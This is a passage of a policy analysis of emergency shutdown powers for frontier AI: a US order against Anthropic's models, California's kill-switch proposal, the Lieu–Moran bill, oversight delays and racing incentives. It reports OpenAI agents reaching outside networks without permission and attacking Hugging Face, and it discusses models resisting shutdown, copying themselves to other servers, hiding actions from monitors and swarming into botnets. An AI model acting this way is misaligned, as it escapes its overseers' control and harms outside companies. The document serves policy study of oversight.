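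Ten days before the order, Trump had created a voluntary scheme under which developers could show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not take part, which makes the scheme hard to call voluntary. OpenAI held back the full release of GPT-5.6 that June at the government's request and gave it first to a small group of vetted partners. Altman did not object to the testing, but he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

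### California's proposed shutdown power

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, the November report that contains California's auditor proposals, recommends an emergency shutdown power, which is not yet law. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to build an off switch. In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside companies, he asked his agencies to reconsider the idea (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law".

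The developer would have to act first. It would prepare a containment plan with its cloud suppliers for stopping training, disabling agents and cutting off access. Independent testers would periodically try out the plan to check that a model could not resist shutdown or copy itself to other servers, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. The state would step in only if the developer failed or refused to contain the danger, as CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* also explains.

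Officials would then need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. UA.News describes the rest of the procedure. Officials must choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, so they could not switch off a whole model if disabling one function would be enough. The order binds the developer immediately, but the developer can challenge it in court and ask a judge to suspend it in the meantime. Once the imminent danger has passed, officials must withdraw the order. The Office of Emergency Services then investigates what happened and updates its safety guidance.

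Fable might have met this test if Sacks's account is accurate, but it clearly would not have if Anthropic's is. Under the California procedure, a judge could have examined the evidence within days and decided which account was closer to the truth.

### The Lieu–Moran bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Lieu complained in an opinion article that officials in June had "nothing between 'do nothing' and a shutdown felt around the world".

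The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offering them to others earned at least $500 million from them the year before. Such a company would have to be able to stop its model from answering, cut off users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut the model down completely. Regulators would also consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving its users to an earlier version. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would operate these controls itself and the government would get no access to its servers. Defying an emergency order could cost the company $20 million a day. That is only about a ninth of Anthropic's daily revenue in the third quarter, but the Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order.

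The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order only after a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents would include a model interfering with an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Unintended conduct that kills ten people or does $100 million of damage would also count.

Lieu has cited both the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's two models as reasons for the bill, but neither would clearly have triggered it. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and the July attack began in an internal evaluation, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. The fear with Fable was that people would misuse it, and the government did not publicly claim that any of the incidents listed in the bill had already happened. In late November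 the bill was still in committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their leadership, wanted it passed before the new Congress met in January.

| | Fable 5 order | California proposal | Lieu–Moran bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence, with no published threshold | Imminent catastrophic threat, or serious risk of losing human control | A listed incident that has already happened |
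| Evidence | None published | Compelling evidence | The secretary's determination |
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | State officials, if the company fails to act | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Measure | A ban on all foreign nationals | The least restrictive one that removes the threat | One in proportion to the incident |
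| Takes effect | Reportedly within 90 minutes | Immediately | As soon as practicable |
| Challenge | A lawsuit or private talks | A court, which can suspend the order | A petition to the secretary within 48 hours, with an answer within five days; an appeals court |
| End | When the department chooses | When the imminent danger has passed | No date |
| Afterwards | No duty to report | Investigation and new guidance | Report to Congress and a check that the company complied |
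| Rehearsal | None | Periodic independent tests | A duty to keep the switch working |

### What an accountable order needs

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers want off switches but haven't made clear who would use them, what they would turn off, or when that would be justified. California has the better trigger for a shutdown, because officials could act before anyone was hurt. The federal bill is better at naming the person responsible and setting deadlines for an answer. A good law would combine these strengths and add what both lack.

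The trigger for an emergency order should be public and cover credible threats as well as past incidents. The Atlantic Council article says some test details must stay classified, but it calls for published criteria that separate a flaw the company can patch from a national emergency. With such criteria, Anthropic and the government could at least have argued about the same question in June.

A named official should sign the order and be available for questioning. Lutnick signed the June letter, but the testing centre had no power to restrict models, and Kessler's bureau, which did, relied on others to evaluate them. The Atlantic Council proposes that the bureau act only on a written finding by the testers. Congress could then question both the people who assessed the danger and the official who acted on their assessment.

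Officials should give reasons for a shutdown order even if some of the evidence must stay secret. They can publish that a safeguard failed, how serious they think the failure is, and what repair would end the order, without explaining how to repeat the failure. The Atlantic Council also proposes sending the full finding to congressional committees within 48 hours. The Lieu–Moran bill requires a report to Congress but sets no deadline.

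A time limit forces officials to justify an order again while people still remember it. The Atlantic Council proposes a 30-day limit, which would not have affected the June order because it lasted 18 days. In American federal courts, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but must explain why, and the order normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. The other side can ask the court to lift it on two days' notice. A 14-day limit would have expired on 26 June, so the government would have had to justify keeping Fable offline for the last four days.

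Appeals have to be quick because an order can do most of its damage to a company before an ordinary lawsuit gets a hearing. Under the Lieu–Moran bill, Anthropic would have had an answer by 19 June, a week before the government eased the controls. But the same secretary who issued the order would have decided the petition, and if the secretary had done nothing, it would have failed. The company could then have gone to an appeals court, which would have had no deadline. California's direct route to a judge is fairer, though the judge would need help with the technical evidence.

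In June, the government ordered Anthropic to exclude foreigners, but Anthropic had no way to identify them, so the order meant a worldwide shutdown. This was the worst practical mistake that month, and a drill would have revealed it to officials beforehand. American nuclear power plants hold a full emergency exercise every two years. An AI drill should include government officials too, since they need to know whom to call late on a Friday afternoon.

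### What an order cannot reach

Officials can order a model offline only if someone within their jurisdiction controls the servers it runs on. California's report concedes that disabling models already running on independent outside servers would be difficult. No order can recall published weights. The Lieu–Moran bill applies to companies that earn money by offering access, so it would probably not cover a developer that only gives its weights away.

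An American order may not reach a copy of the model in a foreign data centre, whether stolen or lawfully hosted. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that tighter restrictions will not fully stop valuable technology from spreading. Users can also move to another model. Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI, told Axios, "You're only as safe as the least safe model on the market."

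Stopping a model also does not undo what it has already done. If OpenAI had switched off its agents halfway through the July attack, the passwords and keys they had taken would have kept working until somebody cancelled them. An emergency plan therefore needs a list of outsiders to warn as well as a way to stop the model.

Fable went offline after three days on sale, so most customers could return to whatever they had used the week before. Switching at 90 minutes' notice would be much harder for a hospital that has used a model for a year to sort urgent scans, or a utility that uses one to balance its network. The Lieu–Moran bill directs regulators to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the possibility of moving users to a backup. An earlier version of the model is a good backup only if it doesn't share the fault. Essential services would therefore still need staff who can do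 the work without the model, or officials may hesitate to issue an order even when it is justified.

The June order also hurt people who were trying to make computers safer. Chatham House notes that Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it days later. Cyber defenders in allied countries lost access as well. Until 26 June, the ban also applied to Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have helped repair the safeguards.

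### Wrongful and missed shutdowns

Officials can mistakenly shut down a model that was safe enough or leave a dangerous one running. Suppose *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *L* the harm it would cause, *s* the share of that harm a shutdown would prevent, and *C* the cost of the shutdown. On average, shutting the model down is worthwhile if *p* is greater than *C*/(*sL*).

Suppose a week offline would cost the developer and its customers $1 billion, and officials fear an attack that would cause $100 billion of damage. If the shutdown would prevent all of that damage, it is worth ordering when the probability of an attack is above 1 per cent. If attackers could do nine-tenths of the damage with other models, the threshold rises to 10 per cent. Anthropic's claim about GPT-5.5 therefore mattered a great deal, because it concerned how much damage the shutdown could prevent as well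 as how dangerous Fable was.

The cost also depends on how long the order lasts. If one day offline costs a seventh as much as a week and still prevents the attack, the first threshold falls to about 0.14 per cent. Officials could reasonably stop a model for a day on weak evidence if they needed much stronger evidence to extend the order. California would instead demand compelling evidence from the first hour, which may be too much when the evidence is still coming in, while the federal bill would let an order continue indefinitely on the original finding alone.

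The calculation leaves out misuse of the power. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says officials are unlikely to use it in time to stop a cyberattack. He thinks they are far more likely to use it wrongly or cause problems nobody foresaw. He also fears that companies would meet the government's minimum standard and stop competing to be safer. The June order is partial evidence against his first point, because both models were offline within hours, but it does more to support his second.

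Wrongful shutdowns do harm that lasts after the model is back in use. Companies may stop showing the government their test results if those results can get a product banned, and competitors may start raising alarms about one another. Still, a mistaken order is easier to put right than a catastrophe the government failed to prevent. That seems a sufficient reason to create the power, with a first order that expires soon and quick access to a judge.

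These safeguards would work less well against an official who acts in bad faith. He could order a model offline for a week because he disliked the company, lift the order before any court ruled, and leave customers unsure whether to rely on the company again. California's investigation after every order would help expose such abuse, but only if the investigators did not work for the official who issued the order.

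## How the time oversight takes compares with the speed of development

An emergency order can take a model offline within hours, but most oversight takes months or years, and developers keep building in the meantime. Other technologies have had the same problem. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known account of it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

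### Collingridge's dilemma

While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to justify changing it. By the time they know enough, businesses and customers depend on it. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling quote Collingridge's conclusion that by then "control has become costly and slow". Studying the technology harder at the start helps only to a limited extent because, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, many effects become evident only once people use a technology widely and build it into their economic and social lives.

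Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923, and carmakers and refiners designed their engines and plants around it. The country did not ban it for road vehicles until 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021. Ignorance only partly explains the delay, because some public-health experts had warned about lead poisoning in the 1920s. For decades officials relied heavily on one scientist, Robert Kehoe, who took money from the lead industry and whose limit for safe exposure was wrong.

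A single frontier model rarely becomes entrenched, because its developer replaces it within months. The industry does, as customers reorganise their work around AI and companies pay for data centres. A regulator that is too late for one model can still set rules for the next, but each year more people have something to lose from a strict rule. *Radical Optionality* similarly says that governments may lock in bad rules if they act early and miss their chance if they act late. It recommends building the government's capacity now, which seems sensible because trained staff are useful under almost any rules.

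### Keeping decisions correctable

Collingridge advised people to choose technologies, and ways of introducing them, that make mistakes quick to find and cheap to fix, because he did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. He also advised keeping several alternatives available and preferring options with low fixed costs, so that a wrong choice wastes less money. He was wary of technologies with long lead times, very large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure. Frontier AI has all of these features except the long lead time. A developer can train a model in months, but needs enormous data centres to do so.

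Collingridge also described a "hedging circle" in energy policy. Planners built extra power stations in case demand grew, consumers used more power because it was plentiful, and the growth seemed to prove the planners right. AI companies that build data centres ahead of demand could fall into the same circle, although it is too early to tell.

For AI models, his advice would favour releasing a model to a few customers first, and selling access through the developer's own servers before publishing any weights. Customers would also keep an older system they could return to. These precautions delay some benefits but make it possible to change course.

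Genus and Stirling criticise Collingridge for not explaining who counts as affected by a technology or how those people could influence decisions about it. His approach also relies on learning from mistakes, so it offers less help with irreversible ones.

### Where the time goes

Oversight delay is the time from the first observable sign of a problem until a correction takes effect. In that time, somebody has to detect the sign, judge what it means, decide what to do and act on the decision. Delays at different steps need different remedies. More monitoring won't speed up a correction if the people who see the alerts don't understand them, or if nobody has authority to respond.

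| Case | Start | End | Delay | Slowest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order against Anthropic's models | Release of Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | Both models offline, 12 June | At most 3 days | None stands out |
| OpenAI's agents | Staff see unauthorised internet access, late May 2026 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, 20 July | About 8 weeks | Judging |
| California's law on frontier models | Introduction of SB 1047, February 2024 | SB 53 takes effect, January 2026 | About 23 months | Deciding |
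| EU AI Act | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | Power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, August 2026 | About 63 months | Deciding |

OpenAI spent nearly all of the delay judging what the signs meant. Rosenbacke and colleagues caution that one case cannot establish a general ratio of building time to checking time, but they think the interval between a warning and an adequate assessment is worth recording.

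Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required an off switch, and SB 53 left that requirement out. By December 2026, the delay on an off-switch requirement had reached 34 months and was still growing.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal barely covered general-purpose models, and legislators added most of the rules for them after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Act became law in August 2024, but the Commission could not enforce these rules until two years later. The European delay is therefore 44 months when measured from ChatGPT's release.

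Comparing the time it takes to pass a law with the time it takes to build a model would also be misleading, because an agency can use a power many times once a legislature has created it. The Commission can now demand documents about a new model soon after it reaches the European market, however long the Act took to pass. The power stays useful only while the law's categories fit the technology, so legislators are better off regulating broad features, such as computing power or access to outside networks, than particular products.

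Faster oversight also has drawbacks. The June order was by far the fastest correction in the table, and officials published the least evidence for it. Legislatures spend much of their time hearing opponents and fixing drafts, so a faster process would lose some of what makes the control democratic.

### How much changes during a delay

If a quantity doubles every *d* months, it grows during a delay of *L* months by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). The results for doubling times of four and seven months, both of which researchers have estimated for AI, are quite different:

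| Delay | Comparable case | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | OpenAI's delay in recognising what its agents were doing | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | Gap between the EU's duties for general-purpose models and its power to enforce them | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 24 months | Roughly from SB 1047 to SB 53 | 64 times | 11 times |

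Because the growth compounds, overseers gain most by shortening the longest delays. With a four-month doubling time, cutting a delay from 24 months to 12 reduces the growth during it from 64-fold to 8-fold, while cutting a delay from two months to one only reduces it from about 1.4-fold to 1.2-fold. Short delays still matter because an agent can do harm during them, which the formula leaves out. OpenAI's models did not have to improve between May and July for its agents to attack Hugging Face.

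The formula also assumes that growth continues at the same rate. With a four-month doubling time, the measure would grow about 55,000-fold over the European Union's 63 months. That figure is unreliable because growth can slow, or the measure can lose much of its meaning, long before then.

### What METR's time horizon measures

The doubling times in the table are for a measure called the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time a task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which an agent should succeed half the time. An agent with a four-hour horizon can do about half of the tasks that take an expert four hours, though the agent may need much less time.

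In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the true value could be much higher. METR (2026) had enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or longer. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains that longer tasks are increasingly expensive to write and check. As a result, the main public measure of how quickly agents are improving has become least precise for the most capable models, which overseers most need to understand.

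The seven-month doubling time comes from METR's full series, which starts in 2019. In METR's January 2026 figures, the doubling time since 2024 is 89 days, or about three months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, gives about four months for METR's stricter measure, the task length at which agents succeed 80 per cent of the time. Four months is probably the better guide to the recent past, but it is based on only a few years of data.

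Horizons also depend on how reliable the agent has to be. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but an 80 per cent horizon of only 27 minutes. The shorter figure is more useful to a business that needs dependable work, but an overseer worried about attacks may care more about the longer one, since an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once.

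The time horizon measures the length of tasks, not their danger. An agent can delete a company's records with a command that takes a person a few seconds to type, while a week spent tidying old code may be harmless. The danger depends on what the task is, what the agent can reach and whether its safeguards work. METR's tasks are also mostly software problems with a clear right answer, and they don't test whether an agent would try to do something harmful. So a 64-fold increase in the horizon doesn't mean a 64-fold increase in risk, but it does mean that agents can do far more between human checks and that two-year-old test results are a poor guide to what they can do now.

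### Evidence that development is speeding up

In an 11-week study inside Anthropic, METR found that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that their benchmark scores have improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

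Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers the real uncertainty wider, at 1.3 to 3 times. The benchmark tasks are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that its latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated their answers as very weak evidence.

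Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to verify, but says the details would show other developers how to go faster. A regulator could still see the details in confidence.

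If the pace doubles, the doubling time halves, and the growth factor over any given delay is squared. With a seven-month doubling time, the time horizon grows 3.3-fold during a year's delay. At twice the pace it would grow about 11-fold, and across METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the pace, it would grow about 5-fold to 35-fold. This is only an illustration, because Anthropic's benchmark index and the time horizon are different measures. But even the low end of the range would leave overseers with noticeably less time.

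### Releasing now or waiting

Delay also hurts the people who would have benefited from the model. A simple calculation can help decide when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose a developer has a finished model that will bring a benefit *B* if it is safe and cause a net harm *H* if it is unsafe, which has probability *p*. The developer can release the model now, or wait one period and learn whether it is safe.

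Releasing the model now is worth (1−*p*)*B* − *pH* on average. If the developer waits, it releases the model only if it turns out to be safe, but the benefit comes later. Let δ be the fraction of the benefit that survives the delay. Waiting is then worth δ(1−*p*)*B*, so it is the better choice when

*pH* > (1−δ)(1−*p*)*B*.

The left side is the harm that waiting avoids on average, and the right side is the benefit it loses. The table uses a benefit of 100, a harm of 400 and a δ of 0.95, so waiting loses 5 per cent of the benefit.

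| Situation | Value of releasing now | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of harm | 90.0 | 93.1 | Wait |
| 1% chance of harm | 95.0 | 94.1 | Release |
| 2% chance, but a stop would avert half the harm | 94.0 | 93.1 | Release |
| 2% chance, but the review catches only half of unsafe models | 90.0 | 89.3 | Release |

With these numbers, the two choices are equally good when the chance of harm is about 1.2 per cent. Nobody can estimate a new model's chance of harm that precisely, so the calculation can't settle a real decision. It is more useful for seeing which facts would change the answer.

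One such fact is whether somebody could stop the model after release. If stopping it would avert half the harm, it makes sense to release a model with a 2 per cent chance of harm. Someone can stop a model only while they control the servers it runs on, so the same model could be worth offering through the developer's own servers but not worth publishing as weights. This example puts numbers on Collingridge's advice that people can decide sooner if they can correct the decision later.

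The quality of the review matters just as much. A review that misses half of the unsafe models takes as long as a perfect one but prevents only half as many disasters, and in this example it isn't worth waiting for. This is a reason to improve the tests rather than skip them. The result also depends on the size of the harm, *H*. If *H* were 10,000 instead of 400, even the review that misses half would be worth waiting for when the chance of harm was above about 0.1 per cent.

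Companies may also calculate this differently from the public. A developer that expected to bear only a tenth of the harm would count *H* as 40 and would release the model unless the chance of harm was above about 11 per cent. Its managers could sincerely believe that waiting was not worthwhile.

### Adopting a technology gradually

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies the same choice for a whole economy over many years. Each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. In a disaster, some industries that switched cannot switch back, and they do more damage the more capable the technology has become.

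The longer a new technology goes without causing a disaster, the less likely it is ever to cause one, so it makes sense for the industries with the least potential for damage to adopt it first and for the others to follow as confidence grows. In one numerical example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20 per cent, and a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. Half of the industries that had switched could not go back, and the damage would be one to five times what the industry produces. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the technology raises annual growth from 2 to 2.6 per cent, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 per cent.

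When the damage a technology could do is greater than what it produces, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly. A faster-improving technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and because its benefits grow so much over time, society loses relatively little by starting somewhat later. If the possible damage is small, faster improvement instead favors faster adoption.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage it causes. The two suggest taxing its use, at a rate set separately for each industry. If the government can't set separate rates, it could keep the technology out of the most dangerous uses until the risk has fallen.

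The figures of 40 and 60 years depend on guesses about the risk, as the paper acknowledges, and on the assumption that society learns at the same rate whether or not anyone adopts the technology, so they are not forecasts for AI. Under these assumptions, after 20 years without a disaster, the chance of one falls only from 20 to about 8 per cent. Real overseers can run tests and watch early users, so they should be able to learn faster. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that it may be worth trying the technology in a few industries if early use teaches people how to use it safely.

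The economist Joshua Gans finds that in many situations, measures applied after harm occurs, especially liability, work better than advance restrictions. Liability lets people use a technology while they learn about it. His conclusion seems right for ordinary harms, but a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets, and Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for caution is strongest in that case.

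### Stops fixed in advance

Stock exchanges reduce delays in oversight by deciding beforehand when to halt trading. American exchanges adopted automatic halts, known as circuit breakers, after share prices fell by more than a fifth on one day in October 1987. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close. It stops again at 13 per cent, and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. The 7 per cent rule halted trading on four days in March 2020 without anyone having to debate the decision during the panic.

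A developer could adopt a similar rule that a training run or test must stop if one of its agents reaches an outside network without permission, and can restart only when someone outside the team approves. Under that rule, the sighting in late May would have stopped some of OpenAI's work immediately, before anyone understood what the sighting meant. The rule would cause false alarms, but a developer can usually restart a test the same day.

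China's experience with stock market circuit breakers suggests that badly chosen triggers can backfire. In January 2016 it introduced a short halt in trading after a fall of 5 per cent and closure for the day after a fall of 7 per cent. The market hit both limits on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator then suspended the system. Investors apparently rushed to sell before trading stopped. AI developers might likewise hurry a release before a threshold applies, or split up a training run to stay below it.

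A share index is also a public number that nobody disputes, whereas evaluators often disagree about a model's capabilities. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who recommend fixing such conditions in advance, concede that a rule only moves discretion to the people who define the trigger and check whether it has been met. Events recorded in a log, such as unauthorised connections, would therefore make better automatic triggers than scores on a disputed test.

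### Defaults and expiry dates

Agencies can cause long delays by missing their deadlines. In 1984 the US Congress, frustrated with the slow pace of the Environmental Protection Agency, wrote penalties for delay into the law on hazardous waste. The agency had to set treatment standards for different groups of waste by fixed dates. If it had not finished by 8 May 1990, a ban on burying the remaining untreated wastes would take effect automatically.

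The threat led the agency to issue the last major set of standards on the day of the deadline, but a federal appeals court rejected parts of them in 1992. The default rules that Kornbluh proposes for AI could, for example, take effect if agencies missed the six-month deadline for defining hazard levels in Senator Kelly's plan. Developers might then have to keep their most capable new models out of broad use until the agencies issued the standards.

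The best default is probably a rule that is clumsy but tolerable for a few months, such as a fixed limit on what new agents may connect to. Companies would be happy to keep a mild default, and Congress might cancel one severe enough to shut down the industry.

Expiry dates also change who suffers from a delay. If permission to run a model lasts until an official withdraws it, the model stays in use while the official hesitates, whereas a six-month permit requires the company to come back with new evidence. Expiry dates matter for test standards too, because with a four-month doubling time, the time horizon grows about 2.8-fold between reviews every six months but 512-fold between reviews every three years.

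Renewal can become automatic, though. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and American presidents have renewed it every year for more than four decades. An expiry date is more likely to work if the applicant has to submit new test results and a different official has to approve them.

### Publishing the time to build and the time to check

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every developer publish two figures for each new generation of models. The first is the time to build, from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second is the time to check, which is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review defined in advance. They don't claim that checking must be faster than building or that any particular ratio is safe, since the length of a review doesn't determine its quality.

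One concern is review debt, the unfinished checks that a developer carries over from one model to the next. Suppose a company completes a model every four months, starting in month 4, and each review takes six months. After two years, the company will have built six models, but a single team reviewing them in order will have finished only three reviews. Hiring more teams would clear the queue, but each review would still end two months after the next model was ready.

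Anthropic's schedule is at least as fast. METR's study there lasted from 12 August to 29 October, and The Indian Express reports that the company finished training one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October. METR was studying the pace of research and had not been asked to approve either model. But a safety review of similar length that began when the first model was ready could easily have ended after the second was trained.

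Rosenbacke and colleagues also want each developer to announce in advance which tests, incident reviews and open questions it must deal with before its next major step, because publishing the figures would not slow anyone down. They would have an independent supervisor keep the clocks and the original logs and publish every exception, since a company could manipulate the figures by starting the clock late or defining the review narrowly. Until such a supervisor exists, a company could publish its own figures along with the definitions it used.

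AI may speed up oversight as well as development, since agents can read far more transcripts than people can. METR already relies on agents for this. Overseers would then need to test the agents, but that would probably take much less time than reading everything themselves.

### Investing in resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think comparisons between regulation and the growth of capabilities are largely irrelevant. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI changes society only as fast as people and organisations adopt it, which may take decades. Factories, for example, needed about 40 years to reorganise around electric motors. On this view, governments can infer little about how much time they have from a 64-fold increase in the time horizon.

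Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to invest in resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. They want governments to improve the security of important software, collect reports of incidents and build technical expertise. They also want defenders to use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few trusted companies, because that would concentrate power and create single points of failure. Because experts disagree widely about the risks, Narayanan and Kapoor favour measures that would help under many different assumptions.

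Resilience affects whether to release a model or wait. If better defences reduced the harm from 400 to 200, a model with a 2 per cent chance of causing it would be worth releasing at once. Resilience also helped at Hugging Face, whose own security detected the attack before OpenAI knew who was responsible. And good security remains useful when developers change their methods, unlike a rule about one kind of model.

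But the July attack also counts against part of their argument. It came mostly from a model that OpenAI had never released, so the slow pace of adoption did not protect Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that better security at OpenAI would have contained the agents, which is close to the UN panel's immediate lesson. But somebody has to make sure a developer has that security before it starts a test, and outsiders cannot do this without some power over what happens inside the company.

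Building resilience takes time too. A small hospital may need months to replace a vulnerable system, while attackers with a new model may need only days to find the weakness. Relying mainly on defences and improving them after each failure is reasonable for frequent, limited harms such as fraud. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, there may be no chance to improve defences after a failure, so an overseer needs to finish checking the model before anyone publishes its weights.

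## Slowing down when competitors do not

A developer that waits for a thorough review loses time to any rival that skips it. Its managers may want to slow down and still decide against it, while managers at every rival reason the same way. A simple game shows how this happens and what might change it.

### Why each developer races

Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The numbers show how much each of them values the outcome:

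| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 3 by slowing down too, but 4 by racing, because it would win B's customers and perhaps a lasting lead. If B races, A gets nothing by slowing down and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing down. Unlike the hunters in Landemore's stag hunt, they would race even if each trusted the other to slow down. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the developers' position that way.

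### A pledge that waits for the other signature

If A simply promises to slow down, it risks getting 0. But A could sign a pledge that takes effect only once B has signed the same text. Until then both are free to race:

| | B signs | B does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| **A signs** | 3 each | 1 each |
| **A does not sign** | 1 each | 1 each |

If B signs, A gets 3 by signing and 1 by refusing. If B refuses, A gets 1 either way. Signing never leaves A worse off and may help it, so A doesn't have to trust B before signing. thezvi interprets Anthropic's share filing to mean that the company would slow down if the whole industry did. That is close to offering to sign, but there is no written agreement for a rival to sign.

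The pledge works only if signatories can detect one another's breaches. After both have signed, each still gets 4 by racing in secret and only 3 by keeping the pledge. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability *q* and the penalty is *F*. Cheating then yields 4 − *qF* on average, which is less than 3 only if *qF* is more than 1. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, the penalty has to be above 2.

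Even without a penalty, B can punish A for cheating by going back to racing, provided it notices soon enough. Suppose the payoffs recur every month and each month counts 90 per cent as much as the one before. If A cheats, it gets 4 a month until B notices and 1 a month after that. A gains by cheating only if B takes at least 11 months to notice. If each month counts only 70 per cent as much, because the developers expect somebody to win the race soon, A gains if B takes at least four months.

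The pledge can also fail if a strong third developer stays out and races, because A and B may then both end up with the 0 they feared. They could agree that the pledge takes effect only if the third developer signs too, but that gives one more company a veto. If five developers all have to sign and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of doing so, the pledge takes effect only about a third of the time (0.8⁵).

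Finally, signatories must face consequences for leaving. A signatory that can quit overnight can prepare in secret and start the new race with a lead. Anthropic was able to drop its pause pledge without anyone else's permission.

*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, has four versions, each addressing more of these problems than the last. In the mildest, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, they agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions. In the third, one auditor tests all their models and everyone pauses if any model fails, which makes breaches easier to see. In the strictest, the law requires testing and pausing, so no domestic developer can stay out or leave.

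### The calls of 2026 and the replies

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading developers published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that the first signatories included chief executives and chief scientists. Nearly half of the 1,134 who signed worked at Anthropic. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz stresses that they wanted a way to slow down later and were not asking anyone to slow down yet.

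Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI's growing ability to build its successors had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second was that the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could go wrong. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A pause made little sense to him in 2023 because researchers could not learn much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. He now thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

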